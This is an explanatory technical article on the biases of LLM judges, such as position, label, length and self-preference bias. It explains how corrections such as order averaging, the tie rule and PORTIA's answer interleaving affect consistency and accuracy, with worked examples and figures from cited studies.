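# Calibrating LLM judges to reduce bias: split-and-merge, batch calibration and the biases that remain

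## How LLM judges go wrong and what calibration means

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses text, most often the answers of other language models. Developers use these judges to rank chatbots, compare successive versions of a model and label training data, mainly because they cost less than human annotators. *AlpacaEval*, an open-source benchmark that runs on LLM judges, lists 1,000 comparisons at $300 for paid annotators and $13.60 for GPT-4.

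LLM judges' verdicts can be quite good. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared GPT-4 with 58 expert annotators on 80 two-turn questions. Where neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time on the first turn, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But GPT-4's verdicts often changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, which has nothing to do with quality. Researchers have since proposed many corrections that adjust only the judge's prompts or outputs, not its weights. It is often unclear whether these make the judge more accurate or only more consistent.

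### The prompt and the verdict

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains a question, two answers and an instruction to choose the better answer. Each answer occupies a slot (first or second) and carries a label, such as "A" or "B". *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) uses a bare version with an instruction to output only "A" or "B". *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests an older template in which the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 and the higher score wins. Some prompts also allow a tie, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-option version that separates "both good" from "both bad".

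There are two ways to read the verdict. A program can search the generated text for it, which works with any model but is brittle: "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" mean the same thing, and a simple matching rule may catch only one of them. The alternative uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The program takes the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict belongs and rescales them to sum to one:

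p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the model puts 0.48 on "A" and 0.32 on "B", then p is 0.6, a mild preference for answer A. A correction can shift this graded output, but obtaining it requires open weights or an interface that returns token probabilities. The probabilities can also disagree with the judge's written verdict, so correcting them does not always correct the text. On multiple-choice questions, *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the most probable first token differed from the written answer in 10.2% of cases for one model and 56.8% for another.

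### The biases

A judge is biased when something other than quality systematically shifts its verdicts. A judge that cannot follow a proof will also get the pair wrong, but this is an ordinary mistake that doesn't favor any particular kind of answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separates bias from such mistakes by measuring it only on pairs that the judge originally got right.

| Bias | What moves the verdict | Example |
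|---|---|---|
| Position bias | The slot | The judge picks whichever answer comes first, and so reverses itself after a swap. |
| Token bias | The option label | The judge picks the answer labelled "A" even when that answer comes second. |
| Label prior | A lean toward one verdict before the content counts | Given two identical answers, the judge puts 70% on "A". |
| Length (verbosity) bias | The number of words | The judge prefers a ten-item list in which five items merely reword the other five. |
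| Style bias | The presentation | The judge prefers the same answer with emojis added. |
| Self-preference | Who wrote the answer | GPT-4 ranks GPT-4's answers higher than human readers do. |

Position bias and token bias together make up selection bias. They are hard to separate because "A" normally comes first, so a label prior toward "A" may reflect either or both. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues renamed the assistants in their prompt, one judge, Claude-v1, went from favouring the first answer on 75.0% of pairs to 11.2%, so much of its preference was for the name. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, removed the option letters from multiple-choice questions. Selection bias in GPT-3.5 mostly disappeared, and they concluded that token bias was a primary cause, though a good deal of bias remained in some other models. *When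 Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) casts some doubt on that conclusion, because selection bias still changed unpredictably when its experiments replaced the letters with rare symbols. Two answers allow only four arrangements of position and label, so Li and colleagues could test them all.

A model's position bias can vary in both size and direction. GPT-4o-mini favored the second position in *BayesJudge* (2026) and the first in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), though the two papers used different material.

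Swapping the order of two answers cannot expose length bias, style bias or self-preference, because these biases depend on the answer itself rather than its position. A long answer, for example, is just as long in the second slot as in the first. Self-preference is also difficult to establish. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a higher win rate than humans did, but they considered their data too limited to determine whether GPT-4 was biased toward its own answers.

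### Two meanings of calibration

Bias calibration means adjusting a judge's prompts or outputs to remove a systematic preference. Probability calibration means making stated confidence match observed frequency, so that verdicts given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In papers on correcting judges, "calibration" mostly means bias calibration, and the word has that meaning from here on.

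A judge can have either property without the other. Suppose humans have picked the better answer in each of 50 pairs, and a judge sees every pair in both orders. That makes 100 prompts, and the better answer comes first in exactly 50 of them.

A judge can be overconfident without preferring either slot. Suppose a judge sees each of 50 pairs in both orders, picks the same answer both times, always with 95% confidence, and is right on 35 pairs. It picks each slot equally often, but its accuracy is 70%, 25 points below its confidence.

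A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still favor the answer shown first. For example, a judge might see 50 pairs of answers, each in both orders, for a total of 100 prompts. On 80 prompts it picks the first answer with 60% confidence and is right on 48 (60%). On the other 20 it picks the second answer with 90% confidence and is right on 18 (90%). Its confidence matches its accuracy in both cases, but it picks the first answer 80 times when that answer is better only 50 times. To choose the same answer in both orders, it must pick the first slot once and the second slot once. It picks the second slot only 20 times, so it can be consistent on at most 20 of the 50 pairs.

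The average probability that this judge gives to the first slot is (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1) / 100, or exactly one half. The average alone would not reveal that its verdicts lean toward that slot. Lowering the overconfident judge's 95% to 70% would fix its probabilities without changing any verdict, so its accuracy would stay the same.

### The measures

Wang and colleagues define the conflict rate as the share of pairs on which the result changes when the order of the answers is swapped. The consistency rate is the share on which the judge prefers the same answer both times, so the two rates sum to one if there are no ties or unreadable outputs. The comparison has to track answers rather than labels, because a judge that always outputs "A" chooses a different answer after every swap. Where the output is a score, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses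 the average absolute difference between the judgments in the two orders.

A low consistency rate does not prove position bias, because a judge that picks at random is consistent on about half its pairs but favours neither slot. For this reason, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, also measure repetition stability (whether the judge's verdicts stay the same across repeated runs) and preference fairness (whether its preferences lean toward one slot). They found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers, so consistency rates from different datasets are not really comparable.

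Accuracy here means human agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the human one. It depends heavily on how ties are counted. The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and the experts drops to 66% when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues include ties and count inconsistent verdicts as ties. Random guessing would score 50% without ties and 33% with them.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between two raters for chance:

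κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe, the agreement expected by chance, is the product of the two raters' rates of using a verdict, summed over all verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example above, Pe is 0.5, so the overconfident judge has a kappa of 0.40 against the human verdicts and the first-slot judge has 0.32. Human agreement varies across studies, so it doesn't set a fixed upper limit for judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between humans, while Wang and colleagues' three annotators averaged only 0.54 against their own majority vote.

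Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) defines Po as the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over items, and Pe as the sum of the squared overall shares of each category. Li and colleagues apply Fleiss's kappa to a single judge by treating its verdicts under swapped slots and swapped labels as different raters. A high kappa here shows that the judge is consistent but doesn't measure its agreement with human verdicts.

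The intraclass correlation (ICC) serves a similar purpose for numerical outputs, comparing the variation between items with the variation among ratings of the same item. Work on judges uses two versions, ICC(2,k) and ICC(3,k), where k is the number of ratings per item. If a judge adds 0.2 to the probability of an answer whenever that answer comes first, ICC(2,k) in its standard definition counts this constant offset as disagreement, while ICC(3,k) ignores it. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, conclude that an ICC(3,k) higher than the ICC(2,k) indicates systematic bias. Li and colleagues report an ICC(2,k) of 61% and an ICC(3,k) of 73% for an uncorrected Llama-3-8B on MT-Bench.

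The last measure is the spread of recall across labels. Recall for "A" is how often the judge outputs "A" when "A" is the right verdict. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues take the standard deviation of the recalls, because counting how often a judge outputs each label misleads when one label is right more often than another. With "A" always first, the first-slot judge has recalls of 96% and 36%, which gives a spread of 30 points. The overconfident judge has 70% for both and a spread of zero. A coin flip, with 50% for both, also has a spread of zero. In computing the standard deviation, *Look at the Text* divides by the number of labels and *CalibraEval* by one less, which would turn the 30 points into 42.

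### Consistency without accuracy

A judge that always picks the longer answer, without reading either one, has a consistency rate of 100%, because swapping the answers' positions never changes its verdict. *AlpacaEval* includes this judge as a baseline. It matched the human majority on 62.2% of pairs, compared with 57.3% for a ChatGPT judge and 65.7% for a single human annotator. If chance agreement is one half, its kappa is about 0.24.

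When one answer was clearly longer, the human annotators preferred it 64% of the time, and *AlpacaEval* suggests that the length bias may lie partly with them. It also warns that crowd workers often favour style over factual accuracy. A judge can therefore agree with people more often if it shares their biases.

A judge that always answers "tie" is just as consistent and even less useful. It agrees with people only on the pairs they called ties, which make up 23% of the MT-Bench data that Li and colleagues used, and its Cohen's kappa is zero.

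For a judge that must choose one of two answers, the relation between the two quantities is simple. Let c be the consistency rate and a the accuracy on the consistent pairs. Each inconsistent pair yields one right verdict and one wrong one, so across both orders:

accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) / 2

Suppose the first-slot judge is consistent on 20 of 50 pairs and right on 18 of those 20. Its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 66%. A correction that makes the other 30 pairs consistent and leaves the first 20 unchanged raises the consistency rate to 100%, but its effect on accuracy depends on how many of the 30 it gets right. Accuracy rises to 84% if it gets 24 right, stays at 66% if it gets 15 right, and falls to 56% if it gets 10 right.

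Zheng, Chiang and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three example judgments to the prompt. They did not make the longer prompt their default because it cost more and because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

### What a correction needs

Corrections differ in what they require from the user. Rewording the instructions costs almost nothing. Judging the answers in both orders needs only the judge's text output, so it works with any model, but it doubles the number of calls, which raised the cost of 80 GPT-4 comparisons from $3.19 to $6.38 for Wang and colleagues. PORTIA, the method from *Split and Merge* (2023), also works through the prompt, by cutting the answers into segments and interleaving them.

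Other corrections need token probabilities. Batch calibration subtracts the judge's average probability for each label over a batch of items. PriDe (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues) and CalibraEval both estimate a correction from extra calls with rearranged prompts, and can apply it to items outside the sample used to estimate it. A user whose provider returns only text cannot run these methods in their original form.

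The remaining corrections need human labels. Wang and colleagues had people label the 20% of pairs on which the judge's repeated verdicts varied most. This raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.5% to 73.8% and the cost from $6.38 to $23.10. Having one person label everything would have cost $30. Of these ingredients, only human labels directly show whether a consistent verdict is right.

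## Judging both orders and averaging

One way to reduce position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and combine the results. The approach goes back to Wang and colleagues, who found that order affected the verdicts even though their prompt told the judge not to let it. When ChatGPT compared its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, Vicuna won 2.5% of the time in the first slot and 82.5% in the second. GPT-4 favored the first slot, where Vicuna won 51.3% of the time, compared with 23.8% in the second. Swapping the order changed ChatGPT's verdict on 82.5% of pairs and GPT-4's on 46.3%.

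### The three steps

In the first step, Wang and colleagues asked the model to write its explanation before its scores. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after a score cannot influence it. They also sampled k explanations per prompt, each with its own scores, at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the output is).

The second step repeats this with the answers swapped and averages the scores. Let Sᵢ(X) be the score of answer X in sample i when X is in the first slot, and S′ᵢ(X) its score when X is in the second. The final score is:

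score(X) = (1/2k) × Σᵢ [Sᵢ(X) + S′ᵢ(X)]

The answer with the higher final score wins. Suppose k is 1 and X beats Y 9 to 8 when X comes first, but loses 7 to 9 when Y comes first. X averages 8 and Y averages 8.5, so Y wins.

The third step sends the most doubtful pairs to people. Each of the 2k samples gives a win, a tie or a loss for X. If p(r) is the share of samples with result r, the entropy of the results is:

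H = −Σᵣ p(r) log p(r)

With k = 3 there are six results. H is 0 if all six agree, 0.69 for three wins and three losses, and 1.10 for two wins, two losses and two ties. A judge that always prefers the answer in the same slot produces three wins and three losses, so H reflects position bias as well as indecision. With ChatGPT as the judge, choosing pairs this way gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random or using six samples from a single order.

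### What each step added

Wang and colleagues tested the steps on 80 questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B. Three of the authors independently labelled every pair as a win, tie or loss, and the majority label served as the reference.

| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy | Cost with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score first, one sample | 52.7% | 44.4% | $2.00 |
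| Explanation first, one sample | 56.5% | 52.6% | $2.00 |
| Explanation first, three samples | 58.7% | 53.2% | $3.19 |
| Explanation first, six samples | 60.9% | 55.6% | $6.38 |
| Three samples in each order, averaged | 62.5% | 58.7% | $6.38 |
| The same, with people labelling 20% of pairs | 73.8% | 71.3% | $23.10 |

The automatic steps raised GPT-4's accuracy by 9.8 points, but 8.2 of those points came without swapping the order of the answers. Taking three samples in each order was only 1.6 points more accurate than taking six samples in one order, a difference of about one question in 80.

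That difference is well within sampling error. The standard error of an accuracy near 62% on 80 questions is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 80), or 5.4 points. The standard error of the difference can be smaller because both methods judged the same questions, but if they differed in correctness on even ten questions, it would still be about √10/80, or 4 points. ChatGPT's gain from swapping was in the same direction but also small, at 3.1 points. The single-order figures are averages over 100 random assignments of the slots, which reduces chance variation from the ordering but not from the choice of questions.

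Consistency improved much more than accuracy. Asking ChatGPT for explanations first and taking three samples cut its conflict rate from 82.5% to 35.0%, while its accuracy rose by 8.8 points. Even before any correction, its conflict rate was lower, at 50.0%, when the prompt asked it to name the better answer instead of scoring both.

The large jump from human help needs careful interpretation, because the human majority label both replaced the judge's verdict on 16 pairs and served as the reference, so those 16 were automatically counted as correct. GPT-4 went from 50 correct pairs to 59, so it had been wrong on nine of the 16. A random 16 would have contained six errors on average. Choosing pairs with high entropy therefore did help to find mistakes, but 21 errors remained among the 64 pairs on which the judge's verdicts varied less.

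### What averaging cancels

A simple model shows which biases averaging can remove. Let p be the probability that the judge gives to answer X over answer Y, and let L = log(p / (1 − p)) be the log-odds. Suppose that three effects add up:

X first: L₁ = q + l + s

Y first: L₂ = q + l − s

Here q is the effect of the difference in quality, l is the effect of the difference in length, and s is the advantage of the first slot. If the first answer always carries the label "A", s includes any token bias as well. The average is:

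(L₁ + L₂) / 2 = q + l

Averaging removes the slot effect whatever its size, and the user never has to estimate it. The length effect remains, as would style bias and self-preference.

Suppose X is the worse answer but also the longer one, with q = −0.4, l = 0.7 and s = 0.9. The log-odds are 1.2 when X comes first and −0.6 when Y does, so the judge gives X 77% in the first order and 35% in the second. It picks the better answer only when Y comes first. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.3, or 57% for X, so the judge now picks the worse answer regardless of order. Without the length effect, the average would be −0.4 and the judge would pick Y. Averaging makes the verdict consistent with or without the length effect, but it can lower accuracy on pairs built so that the worse answer looks better.

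Averaging the probabilities always picks the same winner as averaging the log-odds, because the two probabilities for X sum to more than one exactly when L₁ + L₂ is positive. However, a strong slot effect pulls the average probability toward one half. If s were 4 in the example, the judge would give X 98.7% and 2.4%, which average to 50.5%, whereas averaging the log-odds gives 57%.

The slot effect must also be equally strong in both orders to cancel. If the first slot adds 0.9 for X but only 0.3 for Y, half of the 0.6 difference remains, and the average favors X by 0.3 more than it should.

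Averaging discrete verdicts loses more information. A judge that outputs only its preferred label would choose X in the first order and Y in the second, so the votes would tie even though 1.2 is larger than 0.6. Such a judge gives a consistent verdict only when the combined effect of quality and length is larger than the slot effect. Taking several samples in each order recovers some of the information, because an answer with a probability of 77% should win more of the samples than one with 65%.

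Scores have a related problem at the ends of the scale. Suppose X deserves 9 out of 10, Y deserves 8, and the first slot adds 2 points. When X comes first, it gets 10, the maximum, and Y gets 8. After the swap, Y gets 10 and X gets 9. The averages are 9.5 and 9, so the one-point gap shrinks to half a point. The ceiling cannot reverse the winner if the slot adds the same amount to both answers, but random variation between samples can more easily overturn a smaller gap.

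Recent evidence is consistent with averaging having a modest effect on accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared one order with the average of both for a set of judges and called averaging "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy". One judge, Qwen3.6, lost accuracy because averaging requires two readable outputs, and on 67 pairs its verdict was right in the original order but the swapped run produced no readable output.

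### Counting inconsistent pairs as ties

The main alternative to averaging is to declare a winner only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and to call the pair a tie otherwise. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues proposed this rule for MT-Bench as the conservative option. Their more aggressive option was to judge each pair once, with the answers in random order. This balances the positions over many pairs, but position bias can still affect any single verdict. More recently, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applied the tie rule to verdicts from GPT-5.1.

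In the example above, the rule returns a tie whether or not the length effect is present. It therefore avoids the wrong verdict that averaging gives when the effect is present, but misses the right one that averaging gives when it is absent. This is reasonable if naming the wrong winner does more harm than naming none. But the rule leaves the judge's bias in place, as Shi and colleagues point out, and only changes how the user counts the results.

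The rule also discards how strongly the judge preferred each answer, and it merges pairs that the judge rated equally good with pairs on which it chose by position. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) avoids part of this loss by reporting order-sensitive pairs as a separate category, since the judge could not resolve them. It also counts each pair as one observation, because treating the verdicts from the two orders as independent would double the apparent sample size.

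The rule can produce many ties. In *WARP* (2026), which used it with five judges, Claude Sonnet 4 ended with ties on 46% of comparisons and DeepSeek v3.2 on 63% to 71%, depending on the setting.

Dropping the ties afterwards can make weak judges look strong. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared three judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models:

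| Judge | Agreement, inconsistent pairs counted as ties | Agreement, all ties dropped | Share of votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Without ties, the judges are within four points of each other. They differ mainly in how often they reach a usable verdict, although some of the dropped votes were ties called by people.

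Keeping the ties distorts win rates in a different way. Suppose a model wins 80% of the pairs on which the judge is consistent, but the judge is consistent on only half of all pairs. If each tie counts as half a win, the model's win rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 65%, which is only half as far above 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports this effect in measurements of whether judges prefer answers from their own model family. Judges picked different winners in the two orders on 55.4% of pairs, and the measured family preference roughly tripled when the analysis kept only consistent pairs. The larger figure may overstate the preference across all pairs, because the consistent pairs are probably those on which the judge had the strongest preferences.

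### How large position bias is

The most detailed study of position bias is by Shi and colleagues, who collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave the same verdict in both orders on 82% of pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku did so on 57%. Consistency varied more on DevBench, from 23% for Claude 3 Haiku to 89% for Llama 3.3 70B, excluding one judge whose outputs were mostly unreadable.

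Randomness does not explain these results, because GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time on both benchmarks when the researchers repeated identical prompts. The direction of its bias changed between benchmarks, leaning very slightly toward the second slot on MT-Bench and toward the first on DevBench. Answer length had little to do with how consistent a judge was.

Judges are less consistent across orders when they must pick the best of three answers. Shi and colleagues rotated each answer through every slot, which took three calls per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency fell from 82% with two answers to 67% with three, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 70% to 34%.

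The link that Shi and colleagues found between position bias and the quality gap is partly built into their measure, because they define the gap through the judge's own verdicts:

win rate = (wins + ½ × (ties + inconsistent pairs)) / all pairs

quality gap = |win rate − ½|

The gap can never exceed half the consistency rate, so if the judge is inconsistent on every pair, the win rate is exactly one half and the gap is zero, however different the answers are. Changing the models being compared gives better evidence. When Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with those of the much weaker Alpaca-13B, GPT-4's conflict rate as a judge fell from 46.3% to 5.0%. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rate fell only to 52.5%, so a clear difference in quality did not make the weaker judge consistent.

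Newer judges often show less position bias, though the amount varies widely between models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They showed every pair in both orders and measured how far the first slot's win rate was from 50%. On MT-Bench, it was 0.4 percentage points away for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's verdicts were also among the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in the models that offer it, so these judges may behave differently in normal use.

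This measure can miss position bias, since a judge that favors the first slot on some pairs and the second on others may score near zero. The share of verdicts that change after a swap captures bias toward either slot. Its median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent on JudgeBench.

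For judges that must choose a winner, *Who Judges Matters* gives a test of whether position or chance causes the verdict to change when the answers are swapped. If a judge ignores position and picks its preferred answer with probability r each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most 50%. If it ignores content and picks the first slot with probability f each time, they disagree with probability f² + (1 − f)², which is at least 50%. A disagreement rate above 50% therefore points to position bias, while a lower rate could come from either position bias or chance.

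Recent models still often change their verdicts when the order is swapped. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave matching verdicts in the two orders on 54% to 88% of pairs and Grok 4.6 on 60% to 93%, depending on the experiment and the question asked. The judges could also call ties, so the agreement expected by chance is not 50%.

A model's order bias on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in the MT-Bench test by Norman and colleagues. On SummEval, a collection of text summaries, *BayesJudge* found 908 pairs on which Haiku's verdicts showed an order effect. Haiku chose the second slot both times on 794 of them and the first slot both times on one. Averaging can handle this variation because it compares each pair only with its own swapped version.

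## Splitting and interleaving the answers: PORTIA

PORTIA, from *Split and Merge*, interleaves the two answers in the prompt, so that the judge sees the first segment of each, then the second of each, and so on. Averaging instead keeps each answer whole and cancels the effect of order afterwards. PORTIA is based on how people often compare long texts, a piece at a time. Order also seems to matter most for long answers. Swapping the answers changed GPT-3.5's verdict on 27% of pairs with 1,600 to 2,400 characters of text, and on 55% of pairs with 5,600 to 6,400.

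### The algorithm

PORTIA first finds the places where it can split an answer, which in prose are the ends of sentences. In code, a full stop can mean something else, so PORTIA uses a parser to find boundaries that keep the program's structure intact. It never adds, drops or reorders text within an answer, so joining the segments gives back the original.

PORTIA first splits each answer by length. To make k segments, it finds the k − 1 points that would divide the answer into equal numbers of characters, then moves each point to the nearest permitted boundary. It interleaves the segments of the two answers and asks the judge for a verdict in both orders. If the two verdicts agree, PORTIA returns that verdict and stops.

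If they disagree, PORTIA makes a second cut, this time by content. It tries every combination of permitted boundaries and adds up the similarity of the matching segments:

similarity(x, y) = |x ∩ y| / max(|x|, |y|)

Here x and y are the sets of distinct tokens in the two segments. PORTIA keeps the combination with the highest total and again asks the judge in both orders. If these verdicts also disagree, it returns no verdict. Each pair therefore takes two or four calls to the judge, compared with two for plain order averaging. Answers too short to split go to the judge whole.

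### A worked example

Suppose the question is how to look after a cactus, and k is 3. Answer X has three sentences, so there is only one way to cut it:

- X1: Put it in bright light.
- X2: Water it once a month.
- X3: Use sandy soil.

Answer Y has four sentences: "It needs light. Bright light keeps it green. Water it twice a month. Use gritty soil." There are three ways to cut it into three segments. Counting whole words as tokens and ignoring capitals, the similarities are:

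| Sentences in Y's segments | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 and 3 / 4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1.51 |
| 1 and 2 / 3 / 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.97 |
| 1 / 2 / 3 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Cutting by length gives the first row, which puts one of Y's sentences about light next to X's advice on water. The search picks the second row, where each pair of segments covers one topic. The two segments in the middle pair share four of their five words ("water", "it", "a" and "month"), so they score 0.80 even though they contradict each other on how often to water. Token overlap finds passages on the same subject, but the judge still has to work out which one is right.

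An ordinary prompt would present the segments as X1 X2 X3 Y1 Y2 Y3. PORTIA presents them as X1 Y1 X2 Y2 X3 Y3, and after the swap as Y1 X1 Y2 X2 Y3 X3. Interleaving reduces the distance between the two answers' average positions from three places to one.

But X still comes first in all three pairs, and the prompt still ends with Y. In the paper's prompt, every segment of X is also labeled "Assistant A". PORTIA spreads the position effect over several small comparisons but doesn't remove it, so a judge that favors the first text it reads, or the name "A", can still pick X in one order and Y in the other.

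Across the experiments, GPT-4 chose the answer in the first slot 62.31% of the time without PORTIA and 60.85% with it. Claude 2 moved from 19.46% to 32.04%, closer to an even split but still far from it. ChatGLM2, a small open model, moved away from an even split, from 48.38% to 57.89%. In one failed case, a question about gene editing, GPT-3.5 chose "A" in both orders and each time explained that A's answer was more complete. The researchers suggest that PORTIA may struggle with ethical topics, but a preference for the slot or the label would produce the same pattern.

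### Why three segments

If the two answers have p₁ and p₂ permitted boundaries, the number of combinations to search is:

C(p₁, k − 1) × C(p₂, k − 1)

With 20 possible boundaries in each answer, there are 400 ways to split the two answers for k = 2, 36,100 for k = 3 and about 1.3 million for k = 4. Checking each one takes little compute because it requires a token comparison rather than a call to the judge, but the total time adds up. In the researchers' test, the search took twelve times as long with three segments as with two, and nine times as long with four as with three.

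More segments fixed more pairs when PORTIA used token overlap. On 80 questions with GPT-3.5 as the judge, it made 53.3% of the inconsistent pairs consistent with two segments, 66.7% with three and 73.3% with four. Sentence-BERT, a neural network that compares sentences by meaning, also fixed 66.7% with three segments, but it gained nothing from a fourth and took almost six times as long as token overlap with three. The researchers chose three segments and token overlap as a compromise.

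Each extra segment also adds a heading to the prompt, so the number of added tokens grows in proportion to k. The researchers put PORTIA's total cost at 1.68 times that of the basic method, compared with 3.29 times for Wang and colleagues' combination of sampling and swapping. Their main economic argument was that PORTIA could make a cheap judge good enough to replace an expensive one. At the time, 1,000 judgments cost $2.85 with GPT-3.5 and $29.78 with GPT-4.

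### Effects on consistency

The main experiment used 80 open-ended questions, eight pairs of answering models and six judges. Each judge compared every pair of answers in three formats. In the relation-based format it chose the better answer or declared a tie, in the score-based format it scored both answers from 1 to 10, and in the Likert format it gave a single number from 1 to 7 for how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. This makes 11,520 cases, but only 640 different pairs of answers. The table gives the consistency rate before and after PORTIA.

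| Judge | Relation-based | Score-based | Likert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.44% → 97.03% | 92.75% → 98.00% | 61.50% → 63.50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.12% → 88.59% | 39.22% → 54.84% | 78.91% → 98.60% |
| Claude 2 | 28.28% → 83.28% | 47.34% → 65.16% | 50.62% → 94.84% |
| Qwen | 63.12% → 78.13% | 52.66% → 71.09% | 8.12% → 9.38% |
| ChatGLM2 | 38.44% → 61.72% | 58.59% → 74.06% | 26.72% → 64.22% |
| Llama 2 | 36.41% → 68.75% | no usable output | no usable output |

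Consistency rose in every usable case, by a median of about 17 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 47.46% is an average of relative gains, and Claude 2's consistency nearly tripled in the relation-based format, which raises that average. GPT-4 had little room to improve in two of the formats. Qwen had plenty of room to improve in the Likert format, but it preferred the second answer in over 90% of cases with or without PORTIA.

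GPT-4 also did poorly with the Likert format. It gave a score of 5 in more than 78% of its inconsistent cases, and a judge that gives the same one-sided score in both orders favors a different answer after each swap. The newer GPT-4o showed the same weakness in a later test on 640 new questions generated by GPT-4. Its consistency rose from 91.5% to 99.1% with the score-based format, but only from 34.5% to 37.9% with the Likert format.

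PORTIA also made some consistent verdicts inconsistent. GPT-4 was inconsistent on 38.5% of pairs in the Likert format, and PORTIA fixed 36.09% of these. That alone would have raised the consistency rate to 75.4%, yet it reached only 63.50%. The judge must therefore have started to contradict itself on about 12% of all pairs, where it had agreed with itself before. GPT-3.5 lost about 10% of pairs this way in the score-based format. A user could avoid these losses by judging the whole answers in both orders first and running PORTIA only where the verdicts differ. (The same arithmetic fails for Llama 2. The reported share of fixed pairs could lift its consistency to 50.7% at most, well below the 68.75% in the table, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.)

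Of the eight question categories, coding made up the largest share of the failures, at 17.13%, and roleplay the smallest, at 8.29%. The researchers attribute the failures in code to the tight links between parts of a program. The paper calls these figures failure rates, but they add up to 100%, so they are shares of all failures. Whether coding questions failed more often than other questions depends on how many of the questions were about code.

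### How much of the gain comes from retrying

PORTIA tries again when the judge's verdicts in the two answer orders disagree, and stops once they agree. This rule would raise the consistency rate even if splitting the answers did not help. A judge that guesses at random agrees with itself on half of all pairs. If it gets a second attempt whenever its verdicts disagree, it agrees with itself on 75% of pairs, but is right on only half of those.

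More generally, if a judge agrees with itself on a share c of pairs at each attempt, two independent attempts give at most:

1 − (1 − c)²

Real retries would gain less, because pairs that fail once are more likely than average to fail again. The formula therefore gives a ceiling on what retrying alone could achieve, if interleaving left the chance of agreement at each attempt unchanged. Some of the results are above the ceiling and some are below it:

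| Judge and format | Before | Ceiling from retrying | With PORTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, relation-based | 28.28% | 48.6% | 83.28% |
| Claude 2, Likert | 50.62% | 75.6% | 94.84% |
| GPT-3.5, score-based | 39.22% | 63.1% | 54.84% |
| GPT-4, score-based | 92.75% | 99.5% | 98.00% |
| Qwen, Likert | 8.12% | 15.6% | 9.38% |

For Claude 2 in these two formats, the interleaved prompt itself must have made agreement more likely. GPT-3.5, ChatGLM2 and Llama 2 also exceed the ceiling in the Likert format, though the Llama 2 figure is doubtful. In the other 11 of the 16 usable cases, including all three for GPT-4, the gain is small enough that retrying alone could in principle explain it.

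That does not mean it did. The researchers set the temperature to 0 or switched off sampling, so sending an identical prompt again would usually have produced the same verdict. But PORTIA's second attempt cuts the answers differently, and a small change to a prompt can change a close verdict. Retrying should help most with a judge whose verdicts vary, because a judge that strongly favors one slot will give inconsistent verdicts at every attempt. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini strongly favored the second slot, picking it both times on 273 of its 329 order-sensitive pairs.

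Two controls would separate the explanations. The first would cut the answers at random sentence boundaries and interleave the pieces, keeping PORTIA's two attempts and stopping rule. If it did as well as PORTIA, matching the content would add nothing. The second would leave the answers whole and make a harmless change to the prompt before the second attempt, such as rewording a heading. If that also did as well, the interleaving would be unnecessary too.

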